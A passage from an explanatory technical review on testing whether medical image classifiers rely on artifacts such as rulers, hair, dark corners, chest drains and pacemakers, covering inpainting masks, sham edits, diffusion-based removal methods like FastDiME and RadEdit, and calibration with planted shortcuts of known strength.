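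Medical devices on chest X-rays are harder to mask because many are thin and overlap. In *PCXR-Copilot*, Li, Girten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find tubes, wires and drains in 1,000 X-rays of children in intensive care, then filled the predicted masks with a fine-tuned version of LaMa. The median image contained 19 devices.

No X-rays of the same children without devices were available, so Li and colleagues measured how much of the device signal remained after removal. The average difference in brightness between the devices and the surrounding tissue fell by about two thirds, from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Some signal remained where the masks missed parts of thin devices, where several devices overlapped in the lungs, and near strong edges in the middle of the chest. Part of the remaining difference may also be real anatomy, since tissue under a device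 can be denser than the tissue beside it.

If a classifier's response to a device were proportional to the device's contrast, a true reliance of 0.30 would produce a gap of only about 0.20. If the classifier responded to a faint line as strongly as to a bright one, there would be almost no gap.

Li and colleagues also computed an index of fluid in the lungs from the mean brightness of the lung area. The index had a weak correlation of 0.126 with the share of the lungs that devices covered, which fell to 0.049 after removal. The remaining correlation could come from residual artifacts, or from sicker children having both more devices and more fluid.

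### Scores that hide the direction of the error

Common segmentation scores don't show whether a mask is too tight or too wide. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, published masks for the ISIC 2019 collection, including 9,187 for dark corners, 3,445 for rulers and 621 for ink. They drafted the hair and ruler masks with a network called ChimeraNet, which had a Jaccard index of 0.65 in an earlier evaluation on a similar collection. This index is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap, divided by the total area the two cover.

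The Jaccard index doesn't distinguish a mask that leaves hair in the image from one that is too large. A mask that covers 65% of the hair and nothing else has an index of 0.65, and so does a mask that covers all the hair but is 54% too large. The Dice score, which Li and colleagues used, divides twice the overlap between the mask and the hair by the sum of the two areas. Their score of 77.8% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.64, so it is ambiguous in the same way.

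ChimeraNet's pixel accuracy of 98.23% is even less informative. If hair covers 5% of an image, a mask that misses 35% of the hair still classifies 98.25% of the pixels correctly. Recall, the share of the artifact's pixels that the mask covers, is a more useful score for a removal test.

Wegley and colleagues corrected masks by hand, including dark-corner masks that were "too tight" or "too loose". This is sensible, although a person may miss a faint shadow that affects a classifier. Their hair and ruler masks also share a file, so a test for reliance on rulers would remove the hair as well unless the two were separated first.

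### What widening costs

Dilation adds a strip along the artifact's outline, so it enlarges thin artifacts proportionally more than compact ones. The table shows the effect of widening masks by 4 pixels on each side in a 224 × 224 pixel image, excluding the small areas added at the ends of the hairs.

| Artifact | Original mask | Widened mask | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical chart, semi-axes 30 and 20 pixels | 1,885 pixels (3.8% of the image) | 2,564 pixels (5.1%) | 36% |
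| One hair, 3 × 200 pixels | 600 pixels (1.2%) | 2,200 pixels (4.4%) | 267% |
| Ten separate hairs of that size | 6,000 pixels (12%) | 22,000 pixels (44%) | 267% |

Widening the masks by 4 pixels on each side increases the ellipse's area from π × 30 × 20 to π × 34 × 24 pixels and each hair mask's width from 3 to 11 pixels. Of the 22,000 pixels in the widened mask for ten hairs, 16,000 contain no hair. Widening the mask by only 1 pixel on each side would reduce its area to 10,000 pixels, or 20% of the image, but might miss the hairs' soft shadows.

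How much of an image a mask's margin covers depends on the image's resolution as well as the margin's width in pixels. If software shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide, a 4-pixel margin becomes less than 1 pixel. Li and colleagues used different margins for different types of device, from 4 pixels on each side for most to 26 for breathing tubes and chest drains. A 26-pixel margin is about 1% of the width of an X-ray 2,450 pixels wide, but about 5% of the width of one shrunk to 512 pixels.

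A mask wider than the artifact also replaces a strip of the image around it. The gap can be too large if the fill in that strip removes signs of melanoma at the lesion's border, and too small if the fill adds false ones. The strip may also cover part of another artifact, such as ink beside a ruler, in which case the gap includes the influence of both.

Even on clear skin, filling a larger area can change the classifier's output more. Suppose editing adds 0.002 to the gap for every 1% of the image that is filled. Filling the widened chart mask would add 0.01, and filling the ten widened hair masks would add 0.09. If the classifier relied equally on the two artifacts, its raw gap would still be 0.08 larger for hair. Raw gaps for hair and charts are therefore not comparable, even with the same classifier, inpainter and dilation.

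### Removing dark corners of different sizes

In the dark-corner experiment by Pewton and colleagues, the results of removal varied with the area filled. They grouped their test images by the size of the dark corners, with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions in each group, so the share of images that the network classified as melanoma can be calculated from its sensitivity and specificity. These are the results for the network trained on images without dark corners.

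| Dark corners | Original: sensitivity / specificity | Navier-Stokes fill | Telea fill | Share classified as melanoma: original, Navier-Stokes, Telea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1,818 images) | 0.86 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.30 | 77.0%, 78.5%, 78.0% |
| Medium (976) | 0.91 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.26 | 0.88 / 0.30 | 83.5%, 82.0%, 79.0% |
| Large (846) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.43 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 99.0%, 69.0%, 61.0% |
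| Other (484) | 0.90 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.27 | 82.0%, 80.0%, 80.0% |

Removing small corners hardly changed the results, while removing large ones lowered the share classified as melanoma by 30 percentage points with one method and 38 with the other. But larger corners need larger masks, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the corners from the effect of filling in more of the image.

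The difference between the two inpainting methods comes only from the editing. It was 0.5 points for small corners, 3 for medium ones and 8 for large ones. This suggests that the effect of editing grows with the area filled. For large corners, at least one method must have been off by 4 points or more.

Other evidence suggests that the corners did influence the network. Removing large corners raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.67 with Navier-Stokes and 0.68 with Telea. Shifting every output down by the same amount would not change the AUC, so the network must have become better at distinguishing melanomas from other lesions.

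The medium corners are more puzzling. Pewton and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap of the areas that contribute to a network's prediction. The heatmap averaged about 41 levels brighter over medium corners than over the rest of the image, close to the 48 levels for large corners. Yet removing medium corners lowered the share classified as melanoma by only 1.5 to 4.5 points. Heatmap brightness may be a poor measure of how much an area affects the decision. Or the fill may have stayed dark. Real dark corners fade gradually into the skin, so a tight mask leaves a shaded rim that both methods would extend into the hole. Repeating the removal with wider masks would test this.

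Pewton and colleagues also trained a network on images with realistic artificial dark corners. For this network, removing large corners raised the share of images classified as melanoma from 29.5% to 51.0% with Navier-Stokes and to 39.5% with Telea. The results of the two methods differed by 11.5 percentage points, compared with 8 for the first network.

### What the outline reveals

Even when a mask covers an artifact completely, the classifier may be able to distinguish the fill from real skin. The outline of the fill then shows where the artifact was and often what it was. A long, straight band suggests a ruler, and an ellipse near the edge of the image suggests a colour chart.

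*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a mask alone can reveal about an image's class. The paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and several methods that score each pixel's importance to a classifier's prediction. The highest-scoring pixels formed a mask. A network trained only on these black-and-white masks classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

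They explain the leak in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class. The first term on the right is what the image adds once the mask is known. The second is what the mask contains on its own, and the third is what the mask adds once the filled image is known.

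With a flat grey fill, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask. For example, if colour charts appear only beside benign lesions, a grey ellipse where the chart was identifies the lesion as benign as reliably as the chart did. If the fill is indistinguishable from the original, the third term nearly cancels the second.

To test how recognisable a fill is, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to predict which pixels had been filled. It made almost no errors when the fill was a flat colour, and many more when each missing pixel was set to a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. Fills from a generative adversarial network (GAN) were the hardest to detect.

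But a fill that is hard to detect doesn't necessarily remove the information. In one test, Rong and colleagues replaced the most important 10% of pixels and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 74.9% with the flat colour, 69.7% with the noisy average and 74.8% with the GAN. The GAN may have redrawn features of the removed object from the surrounding pixels.

The 80% result probably overstates the problem for artifacts. The masks come from the importance scores of a classifier trained to recognise the same ten classes, so they are likely to reveal more about the class than a ruler's outline does. Rong and colleagues also trained new networks on the masks, whereas a hospital's existing classifier may never have seen a filled region.

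But even a classifier that hasn't been retrained can respond to a mask's outline. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered objects in ImageNet photographs with black or grey masks that followed their outlines. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This destroyed the mask's shape without changing its area, and usually exposed part of the object. They tested ResNet-50 on both versions without retraining it.

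Leaving part of the object visible helped the network only slightly for sunglasses and obelisks, and for T-shirts the network did better with the intact outline. Colour may also have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are usually grey. In other classes the mask misled the network, which often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the mask was black. An outline can therefore preserve the original prediction or push it towards another class.

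Replacing a ruler with skin that is too smooth could also make the gap too small, because the fill would still form a long, pale band and the classifier might respond to it as it did to the ruler.

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, a way to test convolutional networks without filling the whole masked region. The method passes the mask through the network alongside the image. At each layer, it fills a narrow border inside the masked region with averages of neighbouring values to avoid creating an artificial edge, and discards everything farther in. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half of the image removed in random squares.

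Layer masking could give a useful second measurement for a convolutional skin classifier, but it requires access to the network's layers. It also ignores the area under a ruler, while inpainting replaces that area with skin, so the two results may not match exactly.

Training on masked images doesn't fully solve the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches. It was much less sensitive to grey areas in general, but still relied on the mask's outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

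Changing the mask's shape can also hide the outline. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal (2025)* describes training inpainters with widened masks, enclosing rectangles and random additions, so that the inpainters depend less on the original mask's shape. Enclosing rectangles are practical for charts but not for hair. For the chart in the earlier example, the rectangle covers 60 × 40 pixels, 27% more than the ellipse. For a hair 200 pixels long at 45 degrees, it covers about 141 × 141 pixels, or 40% of the image.

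### Measuring the gap at several widths

Repeating the removal with several widths shows how much the result depends on dilation. At each width, the same widened masks can be used for sham inpainting on matched images without the artifact. Here is an invented example for rulers:

| Widening on each side | Mean gap | Mean sham gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
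| 2 pixels | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 pixels | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 8 pixels | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 12 pixels | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The mean gap keeps growing, so it gives no clear reason to prefer one width. The corrected gap levels off at 0.10 from 4 pixels onwards. This suggests that widening the mask by 4 pixels covers the parts of the ruler the classifier relies on, and that the later growth in the mean gap comes from the extra fill. Choosing the width with the largest mean gap would give 0.17 instead of 0.10.

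A level curve does not prove that the mask covers everything. A shadow may extend beyond the widest mask, and the corrected gap could then change again at larger widths. A change could also mean that the mask has reached the lesion or another artifact. Choosing the widths in advance and reporting the whole curve make these problems easier to see and prevent anyone from selecting a convenient result.

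Studies that vary mask width directly are hard to find. The closest is by Lindl and colleagues, who tested widenings of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels on 100 ImageNet photographs. They scored the resulting explanations by the smallest crop around the top-ranked regions from which the classifier could still recognise the image, so lower scores are better.

| Widening | LaMa, mean score | DeepFill, mean score |
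|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | −1.766 | −1.637 |
| 3 pixels | −1.816 | −1.699 |
| 5 pixels | −1.733 | −1.647 |
| 8 pixels | −1.692 | −1.744 |

LaMa scored best at 3 pixels and worst at 8, while DeepFill scored best at 8. These differences are small compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of the scores spanned more than 1.0 in every case. Lindl and colleagues warn that widened masks can affect neighbouring regions. Their scores measure explanations rather than prediction gaps, but the results don't suggest that one width would suit every inpainter.

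A laboratory can also check its masks in a known-answer test with pasted rulers. Wang and Lu shrank and widened each mask, shifted it in four directions, removed parts of it and added false regions, although they used masks to alter a network's internal values rather than to inpaint. Making the same changes to the pasted ruler's mask would show which kind of error affects the gap most. Real rulers cast shadows, so their masks may still need a wider margin.

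### Accounting for the area of the mask

Sham masks need to match the real masks in shape as well as area. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out squares of ResNet-50's input in different orders and averaged its accuracy over all amounts removed. The average was 0.34 when they covered the most important squares first and 0.18 when they covered squares at random. Covering less important content did more damage because the scattered squares resembled a maze or crossword. A sham mask for hair removal could therefore give the wrong correction if it were one compact block with the same total area as the hair.

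When exact matching is impractical, area can be included as a covariate, a variable whose effect a statistical model estimates and adjusts for. For sham images, one can fit a line

S = a + bA

where S is the sham gap and A is the percentage of the image that the mask covers. For each real removal, subtracting a + bA from the gap then gives an estimate of the reliance.

The line has to come from sham images, because in real removals a larger mask usually means a larger artifact, which may influence the classifier more. Adjusting for area with a line fitted to real removals could therefore remove some of the reliance that the test is meant to measure. The line is also unreliable beyond the areas tested. For example, a line fitted to sham masks that cover 1% to 10% of an image is a poor guide to the effect of a hair mask that covers 44%.

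Dividing the gap by the area of the mask may look like a simpler correction, but it is unsound. It assumes that reliance grows in proportion to area, whereas a classifier may respond to the presence of a ruler regardless of its size. It also leaves the editing effect in the result. If reliance is R and editing adds an amount e for each percent of the image filled, the divided gap is

(R + eA) / A = R/A + e

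Dividing the gap by the mask's area leaves the editing effect e in place and makes the estimate of the reliance R depend on the size of the mask. Suppose a chart and ten hairs each have a true reliance of 0.20 and editing has no effect. With the original masks from the earlier table, dividing by area gives 0.053 per percent for the chart and 0.017 for the hairs, so the chart appears about three times as influential. After both masks are widened by 4 pixels, the values are 0.039 and 0.0046, and the chart appears more than eight times as influential, even though the classifier's reliance has not changed.

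### Excluding masks that touch the lesion

Adjusting for area can't correct all the damage, because a small fill over a lesion's border can matter more than a large one on clear skin. One solution is to exclude images in which the mask touches the lesion. Nauta and colleagues did this when they inserted charts into malignant images. They found no significant differences when they put the 131 excluded images back, so the overlap had little effect on their overall result.

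Excluding images whose mask touches the lesion discards more images when the artifact is hair, which often crosses the lesion. The remaining images may also show smaller lesions than usual, so the result may not apply to the images that were left out. Reporting the gap separately for masks that touch the lesion and masks that do not would show whether it differs between them.

Dilation also affects which images qualify. If 100 ruler masks avoid the lesion before dilation but only 60 still do at the widest setting, 12 pixels, the curve would compare different sets of lesions at different widths. Using only those 60 images at every width avoids this.

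For hair, one can instead remove only the strands that do not touch the lesion. This avoids altering the lesion and keeps more images in the test, but it measures reliance only on the removed hairs, and the classifier may respond differently to hairs that cross the lesion.

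## Whether the gap tracks a shortcut of known strength

Sham edits and wider masks each check one part of a removal test. Checking the whole method requires classifiers that are known to rely on an artifact to different degrees. Researchers can plant a shortcut by selecting training images so that the artifact correlates with the label to a chosen degree. They then train one classifier at each degree and check whether the prediction gap grows as the correlation gets stronger.

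Weng and colleagues did this for pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and for rulers in skin images. They removed the artifacts with FastDiME, their own diffusion method, which finds the mask automatically.

### Removing an artifact with a guiding classifier

FastDiME combines a diffusion model, which generates realistic chest X-rays or skin images, with a guiding classifier, which estimates the probability that an image contains the artifact. The diagnostic classifier under test is a separate network and takes no part in the editing.

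The method adds noise to the photograph for 160 of 400 steps, so the coarse anatomy survives, and then removes the noise step by step. At each step it computes a loss with two parts:

L = λ_c L_c + λ₁ L₁

L_c is high while the guiding classifier still detects the artifact, and L₁ is the absolute difference from the original photograph. For medical images the weights λ_c and λ₁ are 1 and 50. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which small pixel changes would raise the loss, so FastDiME moves the next image the opposite way:

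μ_guided = μ − Σ∇L

Here μ is the diffusion model's usual estimate of the next image and Σ is the variance of the noise at that step. Over many steps, these small shifts change the pacemaker until the guiding classifier no longer detects it.

A classifier gives poor guidance on a noisy image. An earlier method, DiME, therefore ran a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one calculation from the noise that the network predicts:

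x̄ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ

Suppose a noisy pixel has a value of 0.02, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the predicted noise is −0.5. The estimate is then (0.02 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.40. This computational shortcut reduced the time to edit 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

### A mask that follows the edit

FastDiME also uses the estimate x̄ₜ to make the mask. It takes the difference between x̄ₜ and the original photograph, normalises it, and marks every pixel where the result exceeds 0.15. It then widens the marked area by 10 pixels on each side, using a square 21 pixels across. Outside the mask it puts back the original photograph, noised to the current level, much as RePaint does. It recalculates the mask at every step, but only in the second half of the process, because the early estimates are blurred and so differ from the original at every sharp edge.

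Unlike an ordinary inpainting mask, which marks the artifact, FastDiME's mask marks where the guided model has changed the image. Suppose the normalised difference is 0.60 over a pacemaker's metal case, 0.10 along its thin wire and 0.20 at the edge of the heart. The mask will include the case and the edge of the heart. It will miss any part of the wire more than 10 pixels from a marked pixel, so the original wire will reappear there.

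FastDiME also fills the masked area differently from an inpainter. It starts from a partly noised copy of the original pixels there, which an inpainter doesn't use, so some of the artifact can survive inside the mask as well as outside it.

On X-rays with pacemakers, the mask reduced the average pixel change by only 17%, from 0.108 to 0.090. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.30 reduced the change to 0.036. The threshold therefore strongly affects how much of the patient's anatomy stays untouched, even though it is unrelated to the size of the pacemaker.

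Guidance does help with one problem of ordinary inpainting, which tends to redraw what was removed. Weng and colleagues edited 4,000 faces to add or remove a smile. Guided editing without a mask changed the predicted label for 99.8% of the faces. When RePaint then refilled the changed region without guidance, only 64.0% still had the new label. The classifier that judged success had also guided the edits, which favours guidance, but a drop this large suggests that RePaint often restored the original expression.

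### Three strengths of shortcut

Weng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on three versions of each dataset. The artifact appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases and, according to the published version of the study, in 0%, 25% or 50% of the negative cases, respectively. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the correlation between artifact and label is 1, 0.5 or 0.

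The labels were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) for pacemakers, pneumothorax for chest drains, and malignancy for rulers. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to let it out. The training sets were small, with 1,395 images for pacemakers, 2,771 for drains and 814 for rulers.

All three classifiers for each artifact then processed the same balanced test set, in which half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases had the artifact. FastDiME removed the artifact from every image that had it and added it to every image that did not. The absolute mean combines both kinds of edit, so the table also gives the signed mean for each kind.

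| Artifact | Positive cases with it in training | Absolute mean gap | Signed mean, removal | Signed mean, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | +0.40 | −0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.07 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Chest drain | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
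| Ruler | 100% | 0.19 | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Ruler | 75% | 0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Ruler | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

For every artifact, a stronger planted shortcut gave a larger gap. The classifiers processed the same edited images, so editing quality cannot explain the increase unless those trained on stronger shortcuts also reacted more strongly to the editing itself. Weng and colleagues found the same trend with two newer kinds of network, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. This is good evidence that the gap can rank classifiers by how strongly they rely on an artifact.

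The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the classifier relies on the artifact. At the 75% level, a classifier that used only the artifact, and used it as well as possible, would return 0.75 when the artifact was present and 0.25 when it was absent, a gap of 0.50. The measured removal gap for pacemakers was 0.14. The classifier probably used signs of disease too, and it may not have learned the full correlation. The removals may also have been incomplete. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed, because the classifier's true reliance is unknown even though the planted correlation is known.

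Two networks can also learn different things from the same planted correlation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the image regions that matter to different classifiers, without editing any images. On chest X-rays where the patient's sex was the shortcut, the paper's measure fell towards zero as more training cases broke the link between sex and diagnosis. But a ResNet-50 seemed to use cues spread across the whole image, while an InceptionV3 trained on the same data seemed to use more localised ones.

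The three levels also leave out the range that matters most in practice. Bissoto's correlation of 0.10 for rulers corresponds to about 55% of positive cases. Colour charts in Nauta and colleagues' study had a correlation of about −0.30 with malignancy. Both are weaker than the correlation of 0.5 at the 75% level, where the removal gap for rulers was already only 0.01.

### Drains that the removal test nearly missed

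The chest drain results suggest that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when removing the artifact barely changes its output. At the 100% level, the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on test images with the same correlation as its training set and 0.65 on the balanced set, so it must have relied heavily on the drain or on something that accompanied it. Yet removing the drain changed its output by only 0.04 on average. At the 75% level, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and the removal gap was 0.01.

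Incomplete removal is a likely reason. In a separate test on images that all contained the artifact, Weng and colleagues measured how much FastDiME's edits changed the predicted probability that the artifact was present. The average change was 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for drains. The removal gaps at the 100% level follow the same order, at 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04. This suggests that the gap depended on how well FastDiME removed each artifact, although a change of 0.22 could still mean that the drains were gone if the artifact classifier was unsure about many of them before the edits.

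The drain labels may also have contributed. Weng and colleagues had no drain annotations for patients without the disease, so they trained a network to estimate them and prioritized its most confident predictions. Those images might also contain other tubes or show a particular patient position, which would remain after the drain was erased.

The additions offer a way to check the removals. If the images with and without the artifact were otherwise alike and every edit were perfect, the two signed gaps would have the same size and opposite signs. For drains they were +0.04 and −0.22. Suppose the artifact contributes R to the output and editing adds the same amount e to both gaps:

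removal gap = R + e, addition gap = −R + e

Half the difference between the gaps is then R, and half their sum is e. Applied to the published figures, this gives the following estimates of R:

| Artifact | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Chest drain | 0.130 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Ruler | 0.175 | 0.050 | −0.005 |

These estimates rise with the planted correlation for all three artifacts and are within rounding error of zero at 50%. For drains and rulers, they separate the 75% and 50% levels better than the removal gaps do. But the editing effect may differ between removing and adding an artifact, since erasing a drain and drawing one are different tasks. If removals are incomplete, half the difference still understates R. Even so, a laboratory whose editor can both add and remove artifacts should report both gaps.

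### What remains when there is no shortcut

At the 50% level, the artifact carries no information about the label in the training data. The signed gaps are close to zero, as expected, but the absolute gaps are 0.12 for pacemakers, 0.03 for drains and 0.09 for rulers. The absolute gap for rulers is almost the same as the 0.10 measured at the 75% level, so that measure alone could hardly distinguish the two classifiers.

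Part of the remainder for rulers looks like an editing effect. The signed gaps were −0.04 for removal and −0.03 for addition, so the predicted probability of malignancy rose after either edit. Reliance on rulers would make removal and addition move the probability in opposite directions. The test set had 508 images, about 254 for each kind of edit. If the individual gaps were roughly normal, a mean absolute gap of 0.09 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.11 and a standard error of 0.007 for each signed mean. Both signed means are more than four standard errors from zero, so chance differences between the test images are unlikely to explain them.

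A shift of 0.035 accounts for only a small part of an absolute gap of 0.09. Most of the remainder varies in direction from image to image, and there are several possible reasons:

- The edit may have damaged signs of disease in some images and invented them in others.
- Another seed could have given a different output for the same image.
- The classifier may respond to the artifact itself, upwards in some images and downwards in others.

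The last possibility is that the network really does rely on the artifact, even though it had no shortcut to learn, as with Pewton's network and dark corners. A network trained on balanced data can still react to a bright metal object over the chest.

A sham edit could help to separate these explanations. With FastDiME, a reasonably close match to a real removal would be to take the final mask from one, place it on a similar X-ray without a pacemaker, and regenerate that region from the same noise level. Running the pacemaker removal itself on an X-ray without one would be too mild a test, because the guiding classifier would already classify the image as having no pacemaker, so there would be little guidance and little change.

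If the sham edits gave an absolute gap of about 0.12 for the classifier trained at 50%, editing alone could explain the gap that remains for pacemakers. If they gave 0.02, the classifier would probably be responding to the pacemakers. Repeating each edit with several seeds would show how much of the variation is random.

### Where guidance can go wrong

The guiding classifier can respond to signs of the disease as well as to the artifact. If most patients with pacemakers also have enlarged hearts, a classifier trained to detect pacemakers may learn to use heart size. Edits guided by its gradient would then shrink the heart while erasing the pacemaker. The diagnostic classifier would rightly lower its output because the heart looks smaller, but the gap would look like reliance on pacemakers.

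Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease. The classifier then can't use the presence of disease to distinguish images with a pacemaker from those without, although it could still use differences in severity. They also rely on the mask to limit unwanted changes, but the mask follows whatever the guided model changes, so it offers little protection when the unwanted change is large.

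The edit can also fool the guiding classifier. Small changes that mean nothing to a person can flip a network's prediction, and guidance largely stops once that happens, even if most of the artifact is still there. Weng and colleagues attribute most of their failed edits to this. In a removal test, the leftover artifact makes the gap too small. The small changes could also make the gap too large if the diagnostic classifier is sensitive to them.

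Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *PRISM* that classifier-guided editing depends on the biased data and classifiers it is meant to examine. In their example, a guided method was supposed to make a diseased X-ray look healthy, but it left the diseased area almost unchanged because the classifier associated the disease with a medical device. The objection applies most directly when the classifier being tested also guides the edits. FastDiME avoids this by using a separate network to detect the artifact.

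Kumar and colleagues instead used text prompts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays with short captions, then prompted it to redraw each image as a patient without medical devices, with neither a mask nor a guiding classifier. But a text-guided model also learns from biased data. Patients whose X-rays show few devices are often healthier, so the prompt could also remove signs of disease. They present examples in which the disease remained, but they did not plant shortcuts of different strengths to test whether the prediction gap tracks shortcut strength.

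FastDiME's images are also only 224 pixels wide, which suits a diagnostic classifier with the same input size. For a classifier that takes larger images, the fill would lack fine detail, and shrinking the photograph might erase a thin ruler mark before FastDiME could edit it. Weng and colleagues limit their claims to localised shortcuts such as pacemakers, since the mask would not suit a feature that covers the whole image.

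### Keeping the drain and removing the disease

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers with the opposite edit, removing the pneumothorax from X-rays and keeping the chest drain. A classifier that recognises the disease should then return a negative result, while one that relies on the drain should still return a positive one.

RadEdit uses two masks. The edit mask marks the region to change, where a text prompt strongly guides the diffusion model. The keep mask marks the region to preserve, which the method restores after every step. The model can adjust anything outside both masks to keep the image consistent. In the pneumothorax test, the edit mask covered the trapped air, the keep mask covered the drain, and the prompt was "No acute cardiopulmonary process".

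Pérez-García and colleagues edited images to produce 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had only 16, because just 1% of the images in CANDID-PTX, the collection they used, show a drain without a pneumothorax. They ran two classifiers on the edited images. They had trained the first on CANDID-PTX. The second was trained on another collection and had also learned to outline the drain and the pneumothorax.

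| Classifier | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, disease removed and drain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased collection | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained to outline disease and drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier serves as a control. If the edits had left most of each pneumothorax in place, or had left traces that any network would mistake for disease, its accuracy should also have fallen sharply. It fell by 12 percentage points, which may reflect some failed edits and some remaining reliance on drains. The first classifier's accuracy fell by 75 points, so most of that drop probably comes from the drain. This control is limited because two networks can react differently to the same trace. Testing both on sham edits would address this.

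Pérez-García and colleagues also planted an extreme shortcut by training a COVID-19 classifier on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so it could use differences between the sources instead of the disease. Its accuracy was 99.1% on the original test set but 5.5% on 2,774 positive images from which they had edited out the disease. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases from the same source scored 74.4% and 76.0% on the two sets. This is further evidence that the edits themselves did not cause the drop, but it compares only two levels of bias.

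These accuracies measure whether the image without the disease is still enough for a positive result, whereas a prediction gap measures how much the drain adds when the disease is still present. A classifier that returns a positive result for either the drain or the disease alone would do badly on RadEdit's images, yet its output might hardly change if someone erased the drain from an X-ray with a visible pneumothorax.

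Swapping the two masks would turn RadEdit into a removal test. The edit mask would cover the drain and the keep mask would cover the pneumothorax, which would protect the signs of disease more directly than FastDiME's mask does. This would work only where the drain and the pneumothorax don't overlap, and a drain often runs into the space that holds the air. RadEdit also applies its masks to the compressed image, so the original pixels would still need to be copied back into the kept region.

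The same paper contains evidence against letting the editor find its own mask. DiffEdit, an earlier text-guided method, predicts which region to change. When Pérez-García and colleagues used it to remove only the pneumothorax, its masks often included the drain and had a Dice score of 18.4% against hand-drawn ones. LANCE, which uses no mask, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. FastDiME finds its mask differently, so these figures don't apply to it, but they are a good reason to compare its masks with hand-drawn ones before trusting the gap.

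### Newer tests and a way to calibrate the gap

Graded tests of artifact removal are still rare. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) report that their edited chest X-rays can be used to detect shortcut learning in a medical classifier and help reduce it. One of their edits changes the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and that direction is not an artifact.

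The direction of an X-ray affects the whole image, so an edit that changes it uses no mask or fill. The edit may also disturb signs of disease. A separate classifier labeled 99.6% of edited images with the new direction, but another classifier's output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) matched the original label in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches may be that classifier's own errors, so it is hard to tell how often the edit changed the effusion.

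Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, added an artifact they fully controlled, a watermark, to photographs of faces and usually made it bolder when the person was smiling. The network learned to use the watermark, and when the watermark was bold, the network sometimes did not use the mouth at all. They compared ways to correct such classifiers, so they did not measure whether a removal gap tracked the strength of the shortcut.

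Their approach would suit that purpose well. As in any known-answer test, the clean photograph x∗ is available, so researchers could compare the removal gap with the true reliance across several classifiers. Here is an invented example with pasted rulers:

| Positive cases with a ruler in training | True reliance | Mean removal gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
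| 75% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The points lie on the line gap = 0.02 + 0.8 × reliance. The 0.02 is an effect of the editing itself, present even when the classifier ignores rulers. The slope of 0.8 means the test misses a fifth of the reliance, perhaps because the masks don't cover the whole ruler. A ranking alone would not reveal either error, because the gap still rises at every level of reliance.

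Including levels such as 55% and 65% would test the method at the strengths found in real collections. Training several classifiers at each level would show how much reliance varies between networks trained on the same data. The slope might be lower for real rulers, which are harder to remove than pasted ones. The editing effect could also differ for a hospital's own classifier, so its sham gap would have to be measured separately.
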